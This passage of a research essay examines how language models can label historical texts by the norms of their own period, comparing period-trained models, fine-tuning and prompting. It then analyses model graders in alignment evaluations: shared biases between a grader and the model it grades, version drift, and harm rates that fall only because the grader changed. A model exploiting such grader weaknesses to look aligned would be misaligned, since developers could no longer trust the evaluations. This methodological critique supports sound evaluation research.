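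Fine-tuning worked better. After training on about 2,000 passages from the same decade, the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote prose that the program dated about the same as real prose. Human readers were better at telling the difference. The researchers picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as the disease beriberi, which many doctors then blamed on a fungus. Expert readers saw four answers to the same question and had to find the real one. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and GPT-4o's answer 10% of the time.

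In an earlier attempt, three experts judged whether single answers were plausible for 1914. They found this difficult, and their kappa was only 0.55. One problem was deciding "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Anyone labelling an old speech by the standards of its period faces much the same question.

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) measured social change by fine-tuning language models on 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019. They tuned a separate copy of each of three models on each decade's novels. The tuned models then completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", and GPT-4 recorded whether the person was a man or a woman. The share of leadership roles given to women rose from 8% in the 1950s models to 22% in the 2010s models.

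To check the tuning, the team measured what share of the names of people, places and organisations in a model's output also appeared in the novels. For Llama 3 70B and the 1950s, this share rose from 0.4% to 23%. The model had evidently learned names from the books, but that doesn't show it had learned their attitudes to women. Each copy also kept much of what it had learned from modern text. Madhusudan and colleagues present the method as a source of hypotheses, which seems right. Readers could test the trend by counting the women in charge in a sample of novels from each decade.

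### Models trained only on old text

The surest way to keep later text from influencing a model is to train it only on text from before a cutoff date. Economic historians in Zurich did this with Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can fully remove a modern model's hindsight. They write that models trained only on period text reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of that period more reliably, though their essay gives no measurements of this. They hope such models will extend measures of attitudes backwards in time.

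The best-known period model is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on text from the web, so comparing the two can show the effect of the training text. They hoped to release a larger model in the summer of 2026, but studies from that September still used the original.

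Other period models have followed. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced TypewriterLM in June, and *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) described a Classical Chinese model in October.

| Model | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Text up to one of several dates, 1913 to 1946 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | English before 1931 |
| TypewriterLM | 7 billion | English, 1700 to 1913 |
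| Lüshi-1840 | 1 billion | Classical Chinese, intended to end before 1840 |

Some later text still gets into the training data. Talkie contains some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after 1945. TypewriterLM produced an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because library records sometimes date every volume of a journal to the year the journal began, which lets later volumes through. Liu first dated each Chinese book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, but this method matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Even after dating the books much more carefully, Liu found at least four that seem to date from after 1840.

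### Two rankings in Chronologic

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test that can compare all three methods, with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. Each question describes the kind of source the answer should come from. For example, one question is about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the right answer is the one that Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist historian, would have given in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had introduced Western education first. One of the wrong answers comes from a colonial commission of 1882, which credited Macaulay, so a model can choose an answer that sounds old and still be wrong.

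The researchers scored models in two ways. For models whose internal probabilities they could inspect, they calculated how probable the real answer was compared with several wrong ones. The score of an answer is its average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word):

score = (1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | question, earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens and wₜ is the t-th token. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Talkie came first overall. On questions that call for a passage of period writing, it chose correctly 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for its modern twin. Training on old text clearly helped, but the result isn't impressive, since guessing would succeed 12.5% to 25% of the time with one right answer and three to seven wrong ones.

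The other method lets a model write its own answer. For 520 of the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the answer with a real one, without knowing which was which, and the model passed if its answer was at least as good. For the other 346 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 made many comparisons between pairs of answers, each time choosing the one that better fitted the historical context. A formula like the one for chess ratings turned the results into a strength, θ, for each answer:

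P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₐ − θᵦ))

The researchers then converted θ to a scale on which real period answers average 90 out of 100.

One question was how a US Army engineer in 1861 would have compared new smooth-bore guns with rifled ones. GPT-4o wrote that both would remain in use "until rifled technology matures further", and scored 16. The answer probably lost points for hindsight, because under the scoring guide Claude had to reject answers that were too confident that rifled guns would win.

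| Model | Chose the real passage | Free-writing score | Average dating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, before post-training | 24.9% | 12.6 | 30 years too late |
| Talkie, chat version | 23.8% | 32.9 | 13 years too late |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 26.0 | 79 years too late |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | 44.0 | 28 years too late |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | not tested | 53.8 | 3 years too late |
| GPT-5.6 | not tested | 71.7 | 7 years too late |
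| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 71.4 | 4 years too late |

Prompting works much better with newer models than it did in the experiment with GPT-4o. Given only a description of the source, GPT-6 Astra writes prose that a dating program places within a few years of the target date. Newer models also use the details of the description. When Underwood and colleagues shuffled the descriptions so that GPT-5.4 received the wrong ones, its free-writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3. Fine-tuning improved GPT-4.1's period writing but lowered its score on filling gaps in passages, a task that tests logic more than style, from 65.6 to 38.9.

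Claude, as the judge, might favor Anthropic's own models, so the researchers left them out of the comparison. They also had six people compare 90 pairs of answers. Claude's scoring agreed with a human reader 69% of the time, and two human readers agreed with each other 67% of the time. Many of the pairs were deliberately close. A difference of less than about 11 points between two models may be chance, so GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra effectively tied. Because the human readers also live in the present, the human comparison can't rule out that they and Claude share a modern idea of the past.

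### Which ranking matters for labelling

The two rankings differ partly because they cover different models. The ranking based on probabilities doesn't compare Talkie with OpenAI's models, because those models don't readily give usable probabilities.

The methods also test different abilities. A model must have learned how people of the period usually phrased things to do well on probabilities. An 1888 medical textbook called a heartbeat the "real cause" of blood flow, while a modern model wrote "primary driver", a phrase rare before 1960. Talkie has an advantage here because it learned from text that used the older phrases. Free writing requires only one suitable answer, and a modern model can reason at length before giving it. Free writing also requires following complicated instructions, which Talkie does badly.

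Labelling with a codebook depends more on the abilities tested by free writing. The model has to read a speech, apply several definitions and take a named group's norms into account. Following an instruction such as "apply the norms of white abolitionists in 1850" requires the same kind of knowledge as answering the question about Basu.

Chronologic also reports a test closer still to labelling, in which reasoning models saw their own poor answers next to real period answers and had to pick the real one. They chose correctly 71% to 84% of the time, so they recognised period writing better than they produced it. This is encouraging because a coder only needs to recognise things, but judging whether a remark was offensive in 1867 is a different task from spotting an imitation.

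Probabilities might be more useful for measuring attitudes without a codebook. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and calculating how its probability changes when the prompt specifies a different date, country or genre. A similar test could estimate how commonplace it was in 1867 to praise women's moral purity. The results would need careful reading, because a model could assign a high probability to a common insult and a low one to a harmless remark that is oddly worded. The researchers say no model they tested is good enough for such an experiment yet.

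For now, a researcher who wants text labeled by the standards of its period should probably start with a strong modern model and a detailed prompt, and have historians check a sample of the labels.

### No validated labels yet

Nobody appears to have used a period model to label attitudes in old texts and then checked the labels against expert ones. The closest study, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), is about people today. Its 240 participants predicted whether a model would call various situations good, bad or neither. Half of the design used Talkie and the other half used GPT-5.5. Afterwards, participants who had used Talkie were less likely to believe that people used to be more moral. Yakura and colleagues say this doesn't establish what people in the past believed.

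*Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues) estimates past moral attitudes without a period model. The team traced more than 20,000 concepts through 150 years of American text. They measured which words appeared near each other in each decade and trained a program to turn these patterns into moral scores. The scores correlated at about 0.67 with word associations collected from people between 2011 and 2018, which supports the recent scores but provides little evidence about those for the 1850s. The team also checked whether the scores followed some expected historical patterns, such as countries gaining more negative moral associations in wartime, and they did. These checks could catch a large error but not a subtle shift towards present-day norms.

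### Making the past too strange

When told to imitate old prose, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models still exaggerate the features that differ most from present-day norms. In their imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where characters in the actual novels would not, and women are improbably pious.

Levchenko, in *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, found a similar error in a task that involved no opinions. Eleven models transcribed 1,030 scanned pages from Russian books of 1750 to 1800. They often replaced old letters with modern ones, as one would expect from models that learned mostly from modern editions. But some also inserted medieval letters that Peter the Great had abolished decades before the books were printed. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this about once per document.

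Telling the models about the period in Russian clearly helped them keep the genuine old letters. They also inserted fewer false ones, 0.13 per document instead of 0.23, but that difference could be due to chance. Levchenko concludes that the models treat all old language as a single category, and attributes this to a basic limit of their design. That explanation goes too far, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet inserted no medieval letters.

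A model that exaggerates the difference between past and present norms could produce wrong labels that look like an improvement. Suppose a researcher tells a model to judge speeches by the norms of 1850, and the model's output reflects a stereotype that almost any contempt was acceptable then. It will label speeches "not hostile" even when they shocked people at the time. If 30% of speeches were hostile in both 1850 and 2000, but the model misses half of the hostile ones from 1850 and makes no other errors, hostility will appear to double from 15% to 30%. The researcher may see fewer hostile labels for 1850 and conclude that the instruction removed the presentism.

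Priya Satia's point about the Indian rebels of 1857 also applies to these models, because a model that treated racism as unremarkable to everyone at the time would misread the period.

### The argument from ignorance of the present

The case for period models rests on an argument that looks almost true by definition:

1. A presentist error requires applying present-day norms.
2. A model can apply only the norms it learned in training.
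3. A period model has learned no present-day norms.
4. So a period model cannot make presentist errors.

The third premise is false for Talkie, both because some later documents got into its training text and because modern models helped train it. Its developers first used examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar books to teach it to converse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged its answers, and further training made Talkie more likely to give the kind Claude preferred. The last stage used conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an early, smaller version answered in lists, like a web article. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour anachronistic.

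Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. Its training answers could use only words from the old passage they were based on, plus a short list of function words. But Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and a modern model helped choose which answers to keep. Modern preferences could therefore still affect which old sentences were selected, despite the vocabulary rule. The team warns that later social values may have leaked into the model and would be hard to detect.

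The second premise is doubtful because norms can also enter through the prompt. If a period model's training data were perfectly clean, the word "sexism" would not appear in it. A researcher could explain benevolent sexism in the language of 1867, but the model would then be applying a modern definition. Asking whether the speech is disrespectful to ladies might suit the model better, but it would measure something other than benevolent sexism.

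Even if the argument worked, it would protect only against today's norms. Talkie was trained on text up to 1930, by which time British women had won the vote on equal terms with men. When it labels a speech from 1867, its labels can reflect views from the following six decades. British historians were already judging the past by their own present by 1930, a practice Butterfield criticised.

Training a separate model for each decade would reduce this hindsight but make trends harder to measure. Each decade's labels would come from a different model, and the models for early decades would have much less text to learn from. A measured change between 1850 and 1900 might then come from differences between the models rather than between the texts. The same problem can arise when different teams of human coders label different periods.

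Talkie's answers also don't consistently reflect one date. The historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 copies of it what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. His *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (Res Obscura) says it could name Herbert Hoover as the US president in one answer and James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, in another. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) criticises Talkie's slogan, "an LM from 1930", for suggesting that users are talking to someone from the past.

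When Breen asked Talkie about its age, job and home, its answers usually described a man, often one living in London, with a job such as physician or journalist. This reflects who got into print. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library collections, and no collection of printed books can represent people who rarely published. Göttlich and colleagues relay the researcher Ahmad's warning that these models could reproduce colonial hierarchies because records have survived and been digitised unequally. If a period model were asked whether praise of women's purity was demeaning, its answer would be based mostly on what men had written.

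Period models are also less capable, though tests in modern English overstate the gap. Luo and colleagues asked models to choose the most sensible continuation of everyday scenes. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 66% right and Talkie got 51%. After Claude rewrote the scenes in old-fashioned prose, Qwen3-4B fell to 54% and Talkie rose to 52%. But the best modern models are far more capable than Qwen3-4B. Talkie also correctly explained and dated only about a third of a set of historical events from before its cutoff, so it would be poor at interpreting speeches full of allusions.

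Underwood and colleagues suggest that convincing imitations of the past may come from models that reflect more on what they know, rather than from models kept ignorant of later events. Historians are a good precedent. They know what happened later, and the best of them still understand old speeches far better than someone who simply doesn't know about the twentieth century.

A period model could still be useful as a second coder. Its mistakes should differ from a modern model's, so speeches the two label differently would be good ones for a historian to read. It might also help with Egami and Shin's method of combining several models' labels, which can't detect a present-day norm that all the models share. Talkie isn't fully independent of modern models, because Claude helped train it.

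## Model graders in alignment evaluations

The judges that compared imitations of old prose with authentic prose in Chronologic are *model graders*, language models that score another model's output against a written rubric. AI developers mostly use graders for alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Deciding whether a chatbot's reply is "harmful" or "respectful" is much like deciding whether a speech from 1867 is hostile, so the problems with labelling old speeches may also affect these evaluations.

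### From a conversation to a percentage

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) explains how OpenAI measures whether they do. The test has 596 short conversations, each about one clause of the Spec and each with a short rubric. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Under the rubric, any reply other than one haiku fails.

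The model under test writes the next reply. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, then receives the Spec, the conversation, the reply and the rubric, and gives a score from 1 to 7 with a reason. It does this five times, and a median score of 6 or 7 means the reply complies with the Spec. The final result is the share of compliant replies, which was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

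To check the rubrics, people labelled invented replies to each conversation as compliant or not, and the researchers compared these labels with the grader's. When the labels differed, they checked whether the rubric, the grader or the person was wrong. That is better than assuming the human label is correct, but Guo and Wolfe give no agreement rate, and invented replies may be easier to grade than real ones. GPT-5 Thinking also got the highest score in a test it graded itself. It may have been the most compliant model, but if it misreads a clause as a grader, it will probably misread it the same way when writing a reply.

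*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tool for similar work. One model invents situations that might bring out a behaviour, such as going along with a user's delusions, and plays the user. A grader then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and the main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. The team scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared the results with the scores of 11 graders. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The team had refined the instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably gave both models an advantage.

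A rank correlation measures only whether the grader puts transcripts in the same order as people do. If a grader scored every transcript one point lower, the correlation would stay the same, but every transcript that had scored exactly 7 would drop out of the main result. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by checking agreement separately within low, medium and high scores, and found it was best for low and high scores. But they used only 40 transcripts, about three per behaviour, and the people who labelled them also built the tool.

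### The inference from old speeches to graders

The argument that graders share the weaknesses of historical annotation goes like this:

1. Both tasks apply a value-laden definition to a text through a model that has its own prior.
2. In both, researchers check the model's labels against people from one time and place.
3. If the model and those people share a norm, they will agree whether or not it is the right norm to apply.
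4. So in neither task can high agreement rule out that the labels reflect the wrong norm.

The evidence that models have priors about what a label means applies more directly to graders than to historical annotation, because the audits of those priors used recent online comments and words such as "toxic". The priors matter more when a rubric requires judging whether a reply is "respectful" than when it requires counting haiku, because "respectful" leaves more room for interpretation.

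The human checkers are in a better position than coders of old speeches, who have to work out what "purity" meant to an MP in 1867. The checkers know what today's users mean by their words, but they may still be a narrow group, such as the research staff of one company.

In alignment evaluations, unlike in historical annotation, the grader and the model it grades may also agree because they had similar training. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Claude Opus 4.7 scored its successor, Opus 4.8, on how well it followed Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might reflect Opus 4.7's biases, but cited a test of whether a grader gives better scores to work labelled as Claude's. The post objects that this test can detect favouritism but not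 shared mistakes. The objection is correct, because two models that had learned the same misreading would agree even without a label. Outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested Opus 4.8, which provides some independence.

### When present norms are the right ones

The argument holds, but it doesn't show that graders are presentist. When a developer asks whether a reply is respectful to today's users, the grader should apply today's norms, and people living now are the right people to check it. Those same shared norms would distort a label meant to judge a speech from 1867 by the standards of its time.

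This addresses much of the worry, but not when the conversation is about the past. Suppose a user asks how MPs argued against votes for women in 1867, and the model summarises their speeches accurately. A grader looking for demeaning statements about women will find some in the summary, and may wrongly attribute them to the model. Models made a similar mistake with the German speeches, when they attributed to speakers the views those speakers were criticising. If developers trained a model to score well with such a grader, it might learn to make the past sound nicer than it was.

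"Today's norms" also differ between countries. A reply that tells an adult to put her own wishes before her parents' may seem supportive in one country and disrespectful in another. If the grader and the human checkers all share the first country's norms, their agreement will hide the problem. This error concerns place rather than time, but it arises in the same way as presentism, and Priya Satia's question about whose values count applies here too.

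A written standard can change as well. Guo and Wolfe graded GPT-4o against the current Model Spec, and they note that some of the improvement in later models is expected because the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older ones. Grading an older model against the current Spec is legitimate, but citing the 72% as a measure of how well GPT-4o followed the rules at the time would be presentism. OpenAI could measure that by grading the same replies against the version of the Spec in force when it trained GPT-4o.

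### Consistency and accuracy

A grader can give the same score every time and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders on choosing the better of two answers, using three public test collections. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 when the researchers repeated the test, but the order of the answers influenced it more than it influenced any other grader. Each pair was shown in both orders, so the two positions should have won equally often, but one won about 69% of the time.

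Raw agreement can be misleading too. On one collection, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 85% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps, of 34 to 41 points, to chance agreement. Chance can't explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common answers gives a kappa of 0.70. The 85% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, and the kappa probably includes them.

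Researchers can detect a model grader's preference for answers in one position by swapping their order, because everyone accepts that the order shouldn't matter. But they have no similar test for a norm they share with the grader.

The best evidence on how models detect moral values in text comes from Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*. They compared three models with nearly 700 human annotators on more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and pieces of news. The task was to mark whether a text expressed care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The annotators often disagreed, so the study estimated the true labels and each annotator's error rates together:

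P(zᵢ = k) ∝ πₖ Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the true label of text i, πₖ is how common label k is, and θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) is the probability that annotator j gives the label yᵢⱼ when the truth is k. A label from a reliable annotator therefore counts for more. The calculation included each model as one more annotator.

By this measure, the models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. They missed 19.4% of the moral content, compared with 52.7% for people, but wrongly flagged 16.1% of the other texts, compared with 10.1% for people. The extra false positives matter when a value is rare. If 10% of texts expressed care, a model with these error rates would flag about 23% of texts and the average person about 14%, so the model would overestimate the share by more despite its higher accuracy.

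Like Egami and Shin's method, the formula can't detect a norm that all the annotators share. Some of the moral content that people "missed" is also debatable. One post asks whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator" and complains that France did little to support earlier uprisings. No human annotator found any moral content in it, but Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority. An independent expert sided with the models in most such cases. Still, a reader could accept that the post challenges authority but doubt that it expresses care for anyone.

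### Grading accounts of history

For their alignment evaluation *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested historical events, mostly from the twentieth century, and wrote two short accounts of each. One is a factual account that follows mainstream scholarship, and the other follows a distortion that a government or movement has promoted. Five models then wrote about the events in 11 formats, such as museum labels and textbook passages. Three graders judged whether each text was closer to the factual account or the distorted one, and the majority decided the result.

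To check the graders, five people labelled 30 of the texts. The graders' majority agreed with the human majority at 0.724 on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, while the people agreed with each other at 0.560. Ortu and colleagues conclude that the graders are at least as consistent as human annotators.

The comparison favours the graders because it measures how often their majority matches the human majority, but how often individual people agree with each other. If five people and three graders each got 80% of the texts right, with independent errors, any two people would agree 68% of the time, while the two majorities would agree 85% of the time. Graders no more accurate than the people would therefore still show higher agreement. Thirty texts are also very few for events from 45 countries and regions, and no historians took part.

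The individual graders disagreed widely about the same texts. The table shows the percentage that each one marked as not factual.

| Model that wrote the texts | Qwen3 as grader | GPT-5-nano as grader | Gemma 3 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 7.9 | 16.0 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.3 | 17.2 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.2 | 21.2 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 18.5 | 26.7 | 33.4 |
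| Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 36.3 | 39.1 |

Replacing Qwen3 with Gemma 3 as the grader more than triples GPT-4.1-mini's rate on the same responses. Ortu and colleagues say that the choice of grader affects absolute scores but not the comparison between models. That is nearly true here, though Gemma 3 moves GPT-4.1-mini behind Qwen3-32B. It is false for a second test, whose prompts asked for the distorted version. Gemma 3 rated GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3-mini the two worst models, at 90% and 92%, while the other graders rated them the two best, at 72% to 77%.

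The benchmark uses present-day scholarship as its standard, which is reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions today. But Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that the consensus among historians can change. In the 1930s, the mainstream account of Reconstruction was the Dunning school's, so a grader following the same instructions then would have marked Du Bois's account as a distortion.

### A harm rate that falls without any improvement

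Developers often compare a new model with earlier ones. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports slightly more misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5. Such comparisons are easiest to trust when the same grader scores every model with the same rubric, which becomes hard to arrange over several years.

A developer who keeps the same grader also keeps the norms it learned. A grader with the norms of 1930 would still accept *eskimo* as an ordinary word. If the developer replaces the grader, new scores are no longer comparable with old ones, because two graders seldom make the same errors. Revising the rubric changes what the score means, just as a finding of torture came to cover more conduct when the European Court of Human Rights widened its definition.

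Suppose 100 of every 1,000 replies from a chatbot are harmful, both this year and next. This year's grader catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 90 harmless replies, so the developer reports a harm rate of 18%. Next year the developer switches to a grader that catches 80 of the harmful replies and wrongly flags only 18 harmless ones. The reported rate falls to 9.8%, so the chatbot appears almost twice as safe even though its actual harm rate is still 10%.

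To find the cause, the developer can keep *anchor transcripts*, a fixed set of conversations that every new grader rescores. For example, the set might contain 500 conversations from this year, 50 of them harmful.

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful anchors flagged | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Harmless anchors flagged | 45 of 450 | 9 of 450 |
| Harm rate on the anchors | 18% | 9.8% |

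The rate on the anchors falls by just as much, although nobody has changed the transcripts. The whole fall therefore comes from the grader.

The same check works when the chatbot really has improved. If 5% of next year's replies are harmful, the new grader flags 5.9%. The fair comparison is with the 9.8% it flagged on the anchors, which gives a fall of 3.9 points. Comparing with the old 18% would give 12.1. The true fall is 5 points, so the new grader's remaining errors make the improvement look a little smaller than it is.

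### How much real graders change

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured such shifts with 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. Twelve graders correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average scores they gave the same essays differed by up to 219 points. Moving from one version of a grader to the next changed the average in all five cases tested, by as much as 133 points. A school that switched graders between two year groups could have seen its average drop by 133 points with no change in the writing. Recalibrating the graders against essays with human scores reduced this false drop to 0.1 points.

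New versions aren't reliably stricter or more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three graders on proposals for machine-learning research. They describe a grader's score for a text x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b),

where z(x) is the grader's assessment of the text on each criterion, w is the weight of each criterion, b is the overall strictness, and g turns the total into a score. A new version can change any of these, and the remedy depends on which.

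If only b changes, all the scores move up or down together and calibration can correct the series. Qwen came close to this, becoming more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. If w changes, some texts change places in the ranking, and adjusting the old scores can't show which ones, so the new grader has to score the old texts again. If g becomes too flat, the scores stop separating good texts from bad. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but it still wrote a specific explanation for each, so anyone who read a few explanations would have thought the grader was working. Zhang and Yang recommend not using such a grader for that task.

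For graders of values, a change in w is probably the most worrying. A new version of the grader might give more weight to rude language and less to bad medical advice. The average harm score could stay the same while the meaning of "harmful" changed.

Both studies graded the quality of writing or research, so the shifts may differ in size when models grade values, but the results suggest how many anchors a developer might need. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. Checking a yes-or-no label for rare harm would take more than 20 transcripts, because only about two of them would be harmful in the example above. Zhang and Yang's audit takes about 200 scores. They also warn against relying on specially chosen anchors. Gemma became clearly stricter on a set that included deliberately clean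 and flawed proposals, but on ordinary proposals the change was about a third as large and could have been due to chance.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a system that continuously mixes human-labeled anchors into the stream of new conversations and tracks the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels. A change in the chatbot can't affect this gap, because the anchors contain none of its new replies. If the gap moves at about the time the chatbot's scores drop, the system attributes the drop to the grader. It detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 test runs. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

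The human labels on the anchors will eventually reflect the standards of an earlier period. If people in 2031 object to replies that seemed fine in 2026, a new grader that matches their judgments will look too strict when compared with the old labels. Having a new group of people relabel some of the anchors would show whether the disagreement came from the grader or from a change in people's standards.

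### ProgressGym and the lock-in of values

None of this shows whether a change in norms is an improvement. *ProgressGym* (2024) tries to bring that question into alignment research. Its concern is that AI systems could reinforce the values and moral blind spots of their own time, and so prolong bad practices. It provides nine centuries of text and 18 historical language models, and sets three tasks: following values as they change, predicting the next change, and managing the feedback between people's values and those of AI systems.

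The prediction task can be tested fairly on historical text. An algorithm trained on text up to 1800 could forecast the values of 1900, and researchers could check the forecast against text from 1900. But this tests forecasting, and ProgressGym is about moral *progress*. Calling the changes of the past nine centuries progress requires a moral standard, and the people applying it live now. Few would dispute that abolishing slavery was progress, but scoring each century by its closeness to present values would favour whatever view happened to win, much as Butterfield's whig historians did.

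Extending past trends has a similar weakness, because norms can get worse. An algorithm that extrapolated from American historians' views of Black voting rights between the 1870s and 1910 might have predicted further movement in the wrong direction. Measuring the trend is also difficult, because it requires measurement invariance between a model of the thirteenth century and one of the twenty-first.

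*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) considers how present values could become permanent. Models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write, so existing beliefs could become entrenched and diversity could decline. The paper reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after OpenAI released new GPT models. The timing fits the hypothesis, but a new release can also change who uses a model and for what, so the drops are suggestive at best. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) studies influence on users more directly. Its two preregistered studies test whether models given a moral outlook can shift people's moral views, whether the shift lasts for weeks, and whether it affects their views on policy.

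If such influence is common, it will weaken the human checks on graders, because people who have absorbed a norm from chatbots will agree with graders that apply the same norm, and researchers will count this agreement as evidence that the graders are accurate. Human labels collected before chatbots were widely used would be a useful comparison, although they would also reflect older norms.

### Making graders' scores comparable

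A developer should first state whose standard the grader applies. Others can check the claim "harmful according to version 3 of our policy", but not "harmful" alone. Where people disagree about the standard, the rubric can show their reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected rubrics from a crowd for contested prompts, so that readers can see which values lie behind a preference. Scores based on these rubrics also predicted held-out human rankings. The crowd is still a particular group of people, so a developer using this method should report who was in it.

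Published results should give the exact version of the grader, its instructions and the rubric. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, calls for "version-locked" evaluation. When a developer has to change the grader, the old and new versions should both score the same anchors before the old one becomes unavailable. Developers may lose access to a grader without much notice. The provider of one of Sunkavalli's graders, Claude Sonnet 4, cut off access after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. Developers should therefore save full transcripts as well as scores. They should also keep some anchors private so that those anchors don't end up in a future grader's training data.

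Human labels should cover the topics and cultures on which norms are likely to differ, just as the German project sampled speeches from every decade. A random sample of conversations might consist mostly of coding and homework questions and contain almost nothing about religion or family duty. Covering ten topics in five countries, with 100 labels per topic in each country, means collecting 5,000 labels. The coders who read the House of Commons speeches took about eight minutes per speech, and at that pace one set of labels would take nearly 670 hours. A developer who can't collect that many labels could start with the topics on which graders from different companies disagree and, as with old speeches, add some on which they all agree.
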